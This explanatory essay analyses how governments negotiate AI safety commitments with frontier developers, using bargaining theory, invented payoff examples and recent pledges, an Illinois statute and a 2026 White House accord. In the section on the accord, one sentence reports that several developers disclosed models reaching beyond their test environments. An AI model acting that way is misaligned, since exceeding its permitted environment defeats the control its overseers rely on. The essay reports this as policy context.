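# Agenda and scope in negotiating safety commitments with AI developers

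## Who negotiates AI safety commitments, and what scope and leverage mean

A safety commitment is a developer's promise to do or refrain from something to reduce the risk from its AI systems. Typical commitments cover outside testing of a model before release, audits, security against theft, and the reporting of serious incidents. They can be voluntary, contractual, or required by law. Governments negotiate them mainly with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

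Suppose that a regulator in Washington wants independent experts to test each new model before release. The developer will discuss testing only if the talks also cover preemption, the replacement of state laws by a federal law on the same matter, because it wants a single national rule for AI. Someone on the government's side must decide whether to allow state laws onto the agenda. Including them could give the regulator something to trade for earlier or deeper testing, but it could also lead to a concession worth far more to the developer than what it gives up by accepting testing. Legislators would probably have to join the talks too, since a regulator can rarely displace state law on its own.

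Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the parties and issues in a negotiation, which research often takes as given, as choices that negotiators make, and argued that these choices can decide the outcome. In his analysis, adding or removing an issue can benefit only one side, make a deal possible where none was, or destroy a deal that was within reach. He also warned that unforeseen complexity and the cost of bargaining may upset negotiators' calculations about such changes.

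### The parties and their aims

Developers want to release products on schedule, protect trade secrets and avoid costs that their rivals don't face. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024), which sixteen companies agreed to in May 2024, lets signatories withhold details from the public where disclosure would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". But developers do not all want the same thing. A company that already pays for outside testing gives up little by promising it, and may gain if its competitors have to pay too.

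National governments rarely pursue safety alone. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that when the Biden administration announced its first set of company pledges in July 2023, it promised in the same document to protect Americans from harm and to help the country lead in innovation. China's government faces a similar tension. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, suggests that Beijing may have thought strict limits on models would conflict with its wish to show support for AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology firms had done lasting damage. A developer can exploit such mixed aims by offering a government something it values that is unrelated to safety, such as investment.

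US states want to protect their residents under their own laws and keep the power to pass more, but they may be absent from federal talks where others bargain over those laws. The European Union, whose executive arm is the European Commission, wants the same rules to apply across its member countries. Its AI Act already sets legal duties for developers, so EU officials can discuss how a developer will meet a duty without first negotiating whether the duty exists.

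AI safety institutes are government bodies that test models and study their risks. They mainly want access to models early enough before release that their findings can still lead to changes.

Other groups are affected by these negotiations but usually do not take part. Authors, publishers and other rights holders want payment, or at least a say, when developers train models on their work. Employees want protection if they report a danger inside the company, and campaign groups tend to press for binding rules and published test results. In the month of the 2023 pledges, Vice President Harris met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders, but the pledges came from seven companies. Who is excluded matters when judging a deal, because agreement among those present may mean losses for those who are not. John Odell and Dustin Tingley make this point in a chapter of Mansbridge and Martin's *Negotiating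 Agreement in Politics* (2013), citing the eighteenth-century partition of Poland by Austria, Prussia and Russia. Similarly, authors would lose if a government accepted weaker copyright protection in return for better testing.

### Four forms of commitment

The same promise, for instance to admit outside testers, can take four forms. They differ mostly in what happens when a developer breaks it.

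| Form | Example | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | A company announces at a summit that it will allow outside testing | Nobody directly; critics, customers and staff can apply pressure |
| Code backed by law | A developer signs the EU code of practice as a way to meet duties under the AI Act | The regulator responsible for the underlying law |
| Contract | A ministry buys a model on condition that outside experts test it first | The parties to the contract, in court or by withholding payment |
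| Statute | A legislature obliges developers to report serious incidents | The regulator or prosecutor that the statute names, and sometimes private plaintiffs |

A pledge is the quickest kind of commitment to obtain because it requires the least of the signatory. JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI*, a law-firm note on the 2023 pledges, describes their duties as non-binding. In the United States, a consumer protection agency might still act against a company whose public promise misled its customers, but the case would concern the deception, and the agency could not normally order the company to carry out the promised test. Pledges are also easy to revise. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly.

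Generally, only the parties to a contract can sue over a breach of it. Residents of a city near a data center usually cannot, nor can users who would have been safer if a promised test had been run. A statute can bind developers without their agreement, but only within the legislature's jurisdiction.

Voluntary promises can also lead to law. Singer describes how working groups of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, drafted recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and how that work became a basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A developer that signs a loose pledge may therefore be helping to shape a later law, which is one reason to bargain hard over wording that nobody can yet enforce.

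### The terms of the negotiation

*Scope* is the set of issues the parties agree to bargain over. If a regulator and a developer agree to discuss only testing and incident reporting, state AI laws are outside the scope, however much the developer cares about them. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) define scope with the question "What issues are covered?" and separate it from membership (who takes part) and control (how members reach decisions). They also caution that issues are hard to count because they have no natural boundaries. Trade in all commodities might be one issue, or farm goods and manufactures might be two. Similarly, who tests, how long before release and who sees the results could be one issue or three. A negotiator who accepts "testing" as a single item may discover late in the talks that the developer never understood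 it to include publication.

The *agenda* is the scope, the order in which the parties take up the issues, and the draft they start from. A regulator shapes the agenda if it brings its own draft and has the parties settle testing before they turn to state laws, even if the developer chose the issues. The draft can also come from someone other than a government or a company. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that a nonprofit, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles on responsible AI accepted in December 2026 by companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

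A party's *no-deal outcome* is what it expects if the talks fail. For the developer, this might be a release on schedule with only its own tests. For the regulator, it might be a long wait for legislation. Much of the negotiation literature uses the acronym BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Ivey Business Journal's *How No-Deal Options Can Drive Great Deals* gives examples such as going to court, finding another supplier, or doing without.

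The *zone of agreement* is the set of deals that every needed party prefers to its no-deal outcome. If the developer would rather walk away than delay a release by a month for testing, and the regulator considers anything shorter than a month worthless, the zone is empty when they negotiate over testing alone. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, calls this mutual preference a minimum condition for an acceptable deal, so the parties may still fail to find one. The limits of the zone are hard to identify, sometimes even for the negotiators themselves. A veteran of World Trade Organization talks told Odell that most negotiators do not know their own bottom lines.

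*Leverage* is the ability to get better terms because the other side has more to lose if there is no deal. A developer that needs a government contract this year has less leverage than a ministry that can buy a similar model from a competitor.

Leverage is separate from size. At the first AI safety summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. Yet Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that, in late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's safety institute the access they had promised. Although a national government is a large party, this one probably had little to withhold from a company that delayed, because the promise was voluntary. A small testing firm can have considerable leverage if it is the only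 tester a regulator will accept and the developer has already announced a launch date. Having fewer options can also give a party leverage. If a statute forbids the regulator to approve an untested model, the regulator cannot give way on testing under pressure, and a developer that needs approval has to negotiate over other terms.

*Issue linkage* means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. In *exchange linkage*, each side gives way on what it values less to gain what it values more, as when a developer accepts outside testing in return for a single national rule in place of many state laws. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty contains such a bargain. Koremenos and colleagues note that it offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. In *coercive linkage*, one side threatens harm on a second issue to get its way on the first, as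 when a government threatens to cancel a developer's unrelated contracts unless the developer admits testers.

A government can link the same two issues as an exchange or as coercion. If it offers to speed up permits for a data center in return for the developer accepting testing, it is proposing an exchange. If it threatens to hold up permits that the developer would otherwise have received on time, it is using coercion. The difference depends on what the developer would have had if nobody had linked the issues.

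In *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, Mitchell and Keilbach (2001) offer an account of when each kind appears. They studied states harmed by another state's conduct, including cases where the harm runs in one direction, as when an upstream country pollutes a river. If the victims are stronger than the state causing the harm, any agreement is likely to rely on sanctions or coercion, and if they are weaker, on rewards. Their cases were whaling, the ozone layer and pollution of the Rhine, so the pattern applies to governments and AI companies only by analogy.

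A *holdout* is a party that refuses or delays signing, either to get better terms or to benefit from others' promises without making its own. One example would be a developer that stays out of a testing agreement while its rivals' test results reassure the public about AI in general. In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security" that includes some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Their absence alone does not prove a motive, since any of them might have been waiting for better terms or might have disagreed with the text.

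Finally, scope differs from the strictness of any one promise. Extending a test from two weeks to six makes the testing promise stricter without changing the scope, while bringing state laws into the talks widens the scope even if the testing promise ends up weak. The range of models a promise covers is also part of its strictness. According to JD Supra, the 2023 pledges applied only to generative models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, so a company could have kept every promise without testing anything it already sold.

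### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and publish their systems' capabilities and limits. The administration had consulted twenty other governments and said that an executive order and legislation would follow. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the pledges a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation, in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).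 Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House described the commitments as a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 covered more directly what a company should do about a bad test result. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

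Only one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, signed at Seoul, although the organizers had approached others. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments announced by a think tank under China's industry ministry. Singer found strong similarities between these and the Seoul commitments, with identical language in places. The Chinese signatories promised more on data and infrastructure security and made a specific promise about open-source projects. The Seoul signatories made a stricter promise on severe risks, which included thresholds and a duty to stop.

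At the end of 2026, developers were working under public pledges, an EU code of practice backed by the AI Act, and statutes in the EU and some US states. The pledges included a White House accord, which Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* places within a self-regulatory framework.

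## Working out what each side gets if talks fail

Before the regulator in Washington decides whether to let state laws into the talks, it needs to know whether the developer would accept testing if they were left out. If it would, adding them gives the developer a new demand and gains the regulator nothing. If it wouldn't, the regulator has to offer something, find more pressure, or go without a deal. The same agenda can be a mistake or a necessity depending on what each side expects to get if the talks fail, so a negotiator should estimate those outcomes before choosing one.

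### A regulator, a developer and a possible statute

Suppose, using invented point values, that the talks cover only testing. If the developer agrees to a full program of independent tests, it loses 4 points through staff time, delay and exposure of trade secrets, and the regulator gains 10. If the talks fail, the legislature passes a statute with probability *p*. Under the statute, the developer loses 12 points, because the statute is less flexible than a negotiated program, and the regulator gains only 6, because legislators write it without the developer's help. If no statute passes, both sides get zero.

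Without a deal, the developer loses 12*p* on average. It accepts testing alone only if 12*p* is at least 4, so *p* must be at least 1/3. The regulator gets 6*p* on average by waiting, which is never more than 6, so it prefers the testing deal whatever *p* is.

If *p* is 1/2, the developer expects to lose 6 points without a deal and 4 with one, so agreeing saves it 2. If *p* is 1/4, it expects to lose only 3 without a deal, so it refuses over a difference of 1 point, even though the regulator would gain 8.5 from the deal.

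The developer decides by its own estimate of *p*, so a regulator's private certainty that a statute will pass gives it no leverage if the developer thinks the bill is dead. That estimate can be badly wrong. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the legislative history of SB 315, the Illinois bill that became a law on frontier AI. A senator filed it in January 2025, and the record has no action between 11 April 2025 and 7 May 2026. By 29 May, the Senate had amended it and passed it 52–5, and the House had passed it 110–0. A developer that judged the bill in April 2026 by its progress so far would probably have put its chances near zero.

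### What the Nash bargaining solution predicts

The regulator can use the 1/3 threshold to tell whether a deal is possible, but not what terms to expect when several deals would suit both sides. The standard answer is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their no-deal outcomes, among all deals that leave neither side worse off than no deal. If a deal gives the two sides *u* and *v*, and no deal gives them *a* and *b*, the solution maximizes (*u* − *a*)(*v* − *b*).

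Nash derived the product from four conditions. The parties don't pass up a deal that would be better for both. Parties in identical positions get identical gains. The deal doesn't change if one side's preferences are measured on a different scale, or if an option the parties would not have chosen is removed.

Suppose, in the example, that the parties can agree on part of the testing program, and that a share *s* of it costs the developer 4*s* and is worth 10*s* to the regulator. The developer's gain over no deal is then 12*p* − 4*s*, and the regulator's is 10*s* − 6*p*. The product of these gains is largest when *s* equals 1.8*p*, or at the full program if 1.8*p* exceeds 1.

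| Chance of a statute (*p*) | Developer without a deal | Regulator without a deal | Developer's gain from full testing | Share of testing at the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −3 | 1.5 | −1 | 45% |
| 1/3 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 60% |
| 1/2 | −6 | 3 | 2 | 90% |

When one side's no-deal outcome improves, the terms move in its favor. In the table, both sides' outcomes change together because a more likely statute hurts the developer and helps the regulator. But one side can also improve its no-deal outcome on its own. If *p* is 1/2 and the developer finds a way to comply with the statute at a cost of 8 instead of 12, its expected loss without a deal falls from 6 to 4, and the Nash solution falls from 90 percent of the testing program to 65 percent. The developer has made no new threat and the statute may never pass, but the developer gets easier terms because it would expect to lose less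 if talks failed.

The solution assumes that both sides know each other's no-deal outcomes and are equally patient and skilled. Regulators and developers rarely meet those conditions, so the percentages are less useful than whether they rise or fall. In the rest of the example, testing is again all or nothing.

### Agreements made under a threat of legislation

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a polluter cuts emissions voluntarily under threat of legislation. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modeled a regulator that negotiates with a single firm or an industry representative over how much pollution to cut. If they don't agree, legislation follows with some probability. An agreement can cost less than legislation because the firm can choose the cheapest method and the government spends less on administration.

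An earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), found that with one firm there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. The firm generally cuts pollution more when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society as a whole, but this is not guaranteed.

In the version of the example with partial testing, the developer would accept any share of the program up to 3*p*, and the regulator would accept any share above 0.6*p*. Those ranges overlap whenever *p* is above zero, so there is always a deal both sides would accept. With a 10 percent chance of a statute, they could settle anywhere between 6 and 30 percent of full testing. Even a weak threat can therefore produce a deal, but the deal may require very little testing, and a government can still announce it as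 a success.

Two later papers give the model some support. Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010), in *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, ran experiments in which participants faced a threatened tax. They found that the severity of the tax and whether participants could communicate were critical to the outcome. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018) reviews the wider literature and cites several scholars who consider voluntary approaches most effective when a strong regulatory threat accompanies them.

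When several firms are involved, each may hope that the others will do enough to prevent legislation. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. A frontier developer that stays out of a testing agreement may be free-riding in the same way.

The model also takes the chance of legislation as given, but companies lobby to reduce it. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, Glachant (2003) modeled both the threatened rule and its probability as depending on what the players do. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) suggested that some voluntary agreements are weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a stronger one, such as a tax, infeasible. On that view, a voluntary agreement may be evidence that the threat of legislation has already failed.

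A further difficulty is that the threat of a statute gives the developer a reason to agree only to the extent that agreeing makes the statute less likely. The example assumes that a developer that accepts testing will not face the statute. But a federal regulator can't guarantee inaction by Congress, let alone by fifty state legislatures. Suppose that a deal only lowers the chance of the statute from 1/2 to 1/4. The developer then saves 3 on average and pays 4 for testing, so it refuses, although *p* is well above 1/3.

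A regulator can measure emissions in tons, but it is much harder to say whether one testing program is twice as strict as another. This makes it easier for a developer to agree to a commitment that sounds strict but requires little.

### What regulators can change

Legislation is the regulator's most direct means, because it raises *p*. Illinois is the clearest recent example. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a comprehensive law on frontier AI and the first to require independent audits of frontier models (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A regulator elsewhere can now point to an existing statute, which is more persuasive than a bill that might pass.

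Failed talks are worse for a developer when the government controls its access to the market. Under SB 315, from 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus the fees owed. That is unlikely to keep a developer out of the market, since the rule applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer would probably comply because filing is easy, but the threat of a penalty might not get the state much more than the filing.

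Investigations burden a developer even if no statute follows. They take up lawyers' and executives' time and may bring out documents that make legislation more likely. They also reduce the developer's control over what the government knows. SB 315 reduces that control too. From January 2027, it protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they disclose a serious danger or a violation of the law, and they can use a hotline run by the state attorney general.

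Governments have other forms of pressure, such as purchases and approvals on unrelated matters, but those require linking a second issue to the talks.

### What developers can change

Delay helps a developer that is comfortable without a deal for now. Illinois's audit requirement doesn't take effect until 1 January 2028, almost eighteen months after the governor signed the law. A developer that keeps talks about audits going through 2027 may release several models before the law requires an audit.

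A court may block or narrow a statute, which makes the statute worth less to the regulator and less of a threat to the developer. If the developer in the example thinks a lawsuit would cost it nothing and have a one-in-three chance of defeating the statute, its expected cost from a statute falls from 12 to 8. The developer then accepts testing only when *p* is at least 1/2.

A developer can limit its losses from the statute by withdrawing from the market. If it would lose 6 by leaving and 12 by staying, it will leave, and *p* would have to reach 2/3 before it accepted testing. Withdrawal is more plausible from a small market than from a large one, and least plausible when the statute is a federal one in the developer's home country. Political spending also affects *p*. It can help defeat a bill or elect legislators who oppose it, or it can soften the bill's terms without defeating it.

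A government that doesn't understand how to test a model needs the developer's help to write good rules, so it gains little from a statute. Under the White House accord of September 2026, described below, the companies agreed to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices themselves, according to Business Standard.

Control of access to models has a similar effect. Outside experts can test a released product, but they can examine an unreleased model only if the developer allows it or the law requires it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a system under which the government could examine frontier models before release. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the system is voluntary. A company can therefore refuse access or ask for something in return.

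Several of these means work best as threats. A developer that leaves a market loses its revenue there, and a regulator that gets its statute can no longer bargain with the threat of one. Both may therefore prefer to improve their no-deal outcomes and then settle.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new term for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes the chips that many developers use. The accord is one page long and is subtitled "A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

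The accord asks each company for four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how closely it follows its developer's intentions) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
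2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors and ensures that the company acts on them.

Recent incidents prompted the wording on hacking. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

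The companies also accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, and they committed to them either way. But the accord created no new legal requirement. It set no firm deadlines and no clear consequences for a company that fell short, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). It also did not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard. Two companies could therefore both keep their promise while their auditors checked quite different things.

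Some of the missing detail came later. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter that month (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, officials met the companies and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX among the companies in place of xAI.

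Each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. The News International reports that roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity were also due by that date. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027. The News International calls these firm deadlines, but the White House statement that CNA quotes says only that the companies "will aim to" convene the board committees by the end of January. Neither outlet reports a penalty for missing a date or a common standard for the auditors.

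### How Illinois's audits compare

SB 315 also relies on outside auditors, but it specifies much more about them.

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to have an audit | The six companies that signed | Developers with revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train |
| Who the auditor is | An independent auditor or evaluator that the company chooses | An independent auditor with proven competence; neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
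| What the auditor assesses | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework |
| Who sees the result | A committee of the company's board | The public and state officials, in a redacted version |
| When it starts | Companies hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | Annual audits from 1 January 2028 |
| What a breach costs | Criticism | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

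The Illinois rules block some obvious ways to get a friendly audit. A developer can't make payment depend on the result. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

The gap between the two is smaller in other respects. In Illinois the developer writes the safety framework that the auditor checks, although the law lists what it must address, such as thresholds for catastrophic risk and the protection of model weights. Under the accord, auditors judge whether controls actually work, which could be more demanding than checking compliance if they took the question seriously. The accord's auditors should also start a year earlier. The fines are modest, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the audit duty begins, and publication may worry a developer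 more.

For a negotiator, the main difference is that Illinois didn't need the developers to agree, though its legislators had to consider whether companies might sue or leave. SB 315 also affects later federal talks. It lets a developer satisfy the state's requirements by complying with federal ones that Illinois has designated as equivalent or stricter. Morrison Foerster notes that a qualifying federal system must include independent audits. California and New York have no such condition. Unless Congress displaces the Illinois law, weak federal rules will not release large developers from its audits.

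### Did a weak threat produce a weak text?

Segerson and Miceli's model offers a simple explanation for the accord. The companies agreed to fairly loose terms because they had little reason to fear a federal statute. Trump had resisted calls for new AI safety rules, and on the day of the signing he told reporters that the companies should police themselves. An executive who heard this would have thought a strict federal law quite unlikely in the near future.

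But the government may not have wanted anything stricter. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the text as deliberately light-touch and says that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished. If so, the example's numbers don't fit this case, because a regulator that values strict testing at 10 but can't get it is in a different position from one that values it at 2.

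These two explanations are hard to separate, because an administration that dislikes regulation both asks for less and threatens less. If a record of the talks showed that officials had proposed deadlines or a common auditor and the companies had refused, that would suggest a lack of leverage. Mascellino, Basu and Business Standard mention no such proposal. This is weak evidence that none was made, since reporters often don't see drafts, but together with the administration's own statements it makes preference the better-supported explanation.

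Another possible explanation is that six companies with different views could agree only on a minimum. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that they disagreed about the scale of the risks, and quotes Zuckerberg calling the text one "that the whole industry could come to". Amodei, who had argued for slowing frontier development, told reporters that it was only a start. These differences would add to the effect of the weak threat. If testing lowered one developer's payoff by 6 points instead of 4, that developer would hold out until *p* reached 1/2. A government that insists on every signature needs a threat strong enough to persuade the least willing company, or it has to write a text that company will accept.

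State law complicates the claim further. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national compliance standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as nationwide. By September 2026 the large developers among the signatories were already facing mandatory audits, so the threat of state legislation was strong. But federal negotiators could not use it as leverage, because the accord could not cancel those audits. A company would face them whether or not it signed, so they gave it no reason to make a stricter federal promise.

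The December dates don't settle the matter either. They came after news of an AI breakthrough that raised fears for encryption, and The News International describes the meeting in that context. Greater alarm might have made regulation seem more likely and the companies more willing to accept dates, although the government and the companies agreed at the meeting that the discoveries posed no immediate, widespread threat. Or officials might have planned from the start to sign a short text and fill in the details later.

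How to get a stricter accord depends on which explanation is right. If the companies resisted stricter terms, a credible bill in Congress might change their answer. If the administration didn't want them, the bill would help only if its supporters could pass it without the White House or win a place in the talks.

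## Deciding whether to add an issue

If the developer refuses a deal on testing alone, the regulator can offer something in return, most obviously the single national rulebook that the developer wants. Adding the rulebook to the negotiation could get the regulator much more than testing, or leave the regulator with less than it would have had otherwise. The result depends on how likely a statute is, who writes the final offer, and whether Congress would cooperate.

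### The case for trading across issues

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) write that most well-publicized proposals to link issues looked like attempts by countries to extend their power over one issue to others. Drawing on the economic theory of exchange, they considered another reason, which is that both sides may gain from linking issues and may complete more agreements as a result. The same reasoning applies to a regulator and a developer only on certain premises.

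For a trade to benefit both sides, they have to rank the issues differently. In the example, which uses invented points, testing costs the developer 4 and is worth 10 to the regulator. Suppose a national rulebook is worth 9 to the developer, because it could stop following several states' rules. Suppose also that the rulebook costs the regulator 3, because it loses the help of state enforcers. If they trade the rulebook for testing, each side gets something it values more than what it gives up. If the rulebook cost the regulator 10 or more, the trade would leave the regulator no better off than having neither.

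A negotiator must also be free to offer a concession on the issue. An official who buys software for a ministry can't promise that a prosecutor will close an investigation. Even where the law allows a trade, the public may consider it improper, as people probably would if a government dropped a fraud case in return for safety tests.

Finally, both sides must be able to deliver what they promise. When the Obama administration tried to empty the prison at Guantánamo Bay, it discussed paying Yemen to take back the Yemeni detainees. The deal failed because Yemen couldn't promise to hold them for more than a few weeks. The regulator in the example has a similar problem, since only Congress can replace state laws with national rules.

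If these premises hold, some package is better for both sides than exchanging nothing. It doesn't follow that the two sides will find it, that it is the regulator's best available deal, or that it is good for people outside the talks.

In 1980, the political scientist Ernst Haas distinguished tactical linkage, which joins issues connected only by the bargain, from substantive linkage, which joins issues because the parties understand that solving one depends on the other. Testing and audits are substantively linked, because an auditor who checks a developer's safety controls needs the test results. A national rulebook is only partly linked to testing in this way. A federal testing program is a reason to displace state laws that require similar tests, since the developer would otherwise do the same work twice, but it is not a reason to displace a state law on deepfakes.

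A tactical link is acceptable in itself, but it is likely to last only while both sides want the trade. A negotiator can check which kind of link is on offer by asking whether anyone would combine the issues if neither side needed a concession.

### Seven packages

Suppose the regulator also wants annual audits. If they are included, the developer loses 3 points and the regulator gains 5. As before, the developer expects to lose 12*p* without a deal and the regulator expects to gain 6*p*, where *p* is the chance of a statute. Each side accepts any package at least as good as its no-deal outcome. The three issues can form seven packages.

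| Package | Developer | Regulator | Both together | Developer accepts if | Regulator accepts if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | −4 | 10 | 6 | *p* is at least 1/3 | always |
| Audits | −3 | 5 | 2 | *p* is at least 1/4 | *p* is at most 5/6 |
| Rulebook | 9 | −3 | 6 | always | never |
| Testing and audits | −7 | 15 | 8 | *p* is at least 7/12 | always |
| Testing and rulebook | 5 | 7 | 12 | always | always |
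| Audits and rulebook | 6 | 2 | 8 | always | *p* is at most 1/3 |
| All three | 2 | 12 | 14 | always | always |

Adding the points for all three issues gives the developer −4 − 3 + 9 = 2 and the regulator 10 + 5 − 3 = 12. The developer loses 4 + 3 = 7 points if it accepts testing and audits, and expects to lose 12*p* otherwise. It accepts if 12*p* is at least 7, which means *p* is at least 7/12, or about 58 percent.

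Suppose first that the regulator makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The regulator would most like testing and audits without the rulebook, worth 15 to it, but the developer refuses that package when *p* is below 7/12. The regulator's next choice is all three issues, worth 12, which the developer always accepts. The regulator therefore wants the rulebook included when *p* is below 7/12 and excluded otherwise.

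The rulebook helps the regulator most when the threat of a statute is weak. If *p* is 0.3, the developer expects to lose 3.6 without a deal. It would accept audits alone, which would lose it 3, but refuse testing, which would lose it 4, so the regulator gets 5 without the rulebook. Adding the rulebook raises that to 12. If *p* is 1/2, the developer would accept testing alone, and adding the rulebook raises the regulator's payoff only from 10 to 12.

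### Who writes the offer

Suppose that *p* is still 0.3 but the developer makes the final offer. The regulator expects 1.8 points from waiting, so it accepts anything worth more than that. If the rulebook is on the agenda, the developer offers audits and the rulebook, which gives the developer 6 points and the regulator 2. Without the rulebook, the developer's best choice is to offer audits alone, because it then loses 3 points instead of an expected 3.6, and the regulator gets 5. Adding the rulebook therefore cuts the regulator's result from 5 to 2, whereas under the regulator's own draft it would raise that result to 12.

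The next table gives the regulator's points for other values of *p*.

| Chance of a statute (*p*) | Regulator drafts, no rulebook | Regulator drafts, rulebook on agenda | Developer drafts, no rulebook | Developer drafts, rulebook on agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | 6*p* (no deal) | 12 | 6*p* (no deal) | 2 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| 1/3 to 7/12 | 10 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| 7/12 to 5/6 | 15 | 15 (leaves it out) | 5 | 7 |
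| Above 5/6 | 15 | 15 (leaves it out) | 10 | 7 |

Adding the rulebook can help the regulator even when the developer writes the draft. When *p* is between 1/3 and 5/6, the regulator would refuse audits with the rulebook because it expects more from waiting than the 2 points that offer is worth. The developer then has to offer testing with the rulebook, which gives the regulator 7 points rather than the 5 it would get from audits alone. When *p* is above 5/6, the regulator would refuse even audits alone, so without the rulebook the developer would have to offer testing, worth 10 points. Adding the rulebook in that case leaves the regulator with 3 fewer points.

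A regulator that can't write the final offer can still limit what goes into it. Suppose both sides agree before the talks that any deal including the rulebook must also include testing. At *p* = 0.3, the developer can no longer offer audits and the rulebook, so it offers testing and the rulebook, and the regulator gets 7 instead of 2. The developer should be willing to agree, since it gains 5 points under this condition but loses 3 if the rulebook stays off the agenda.

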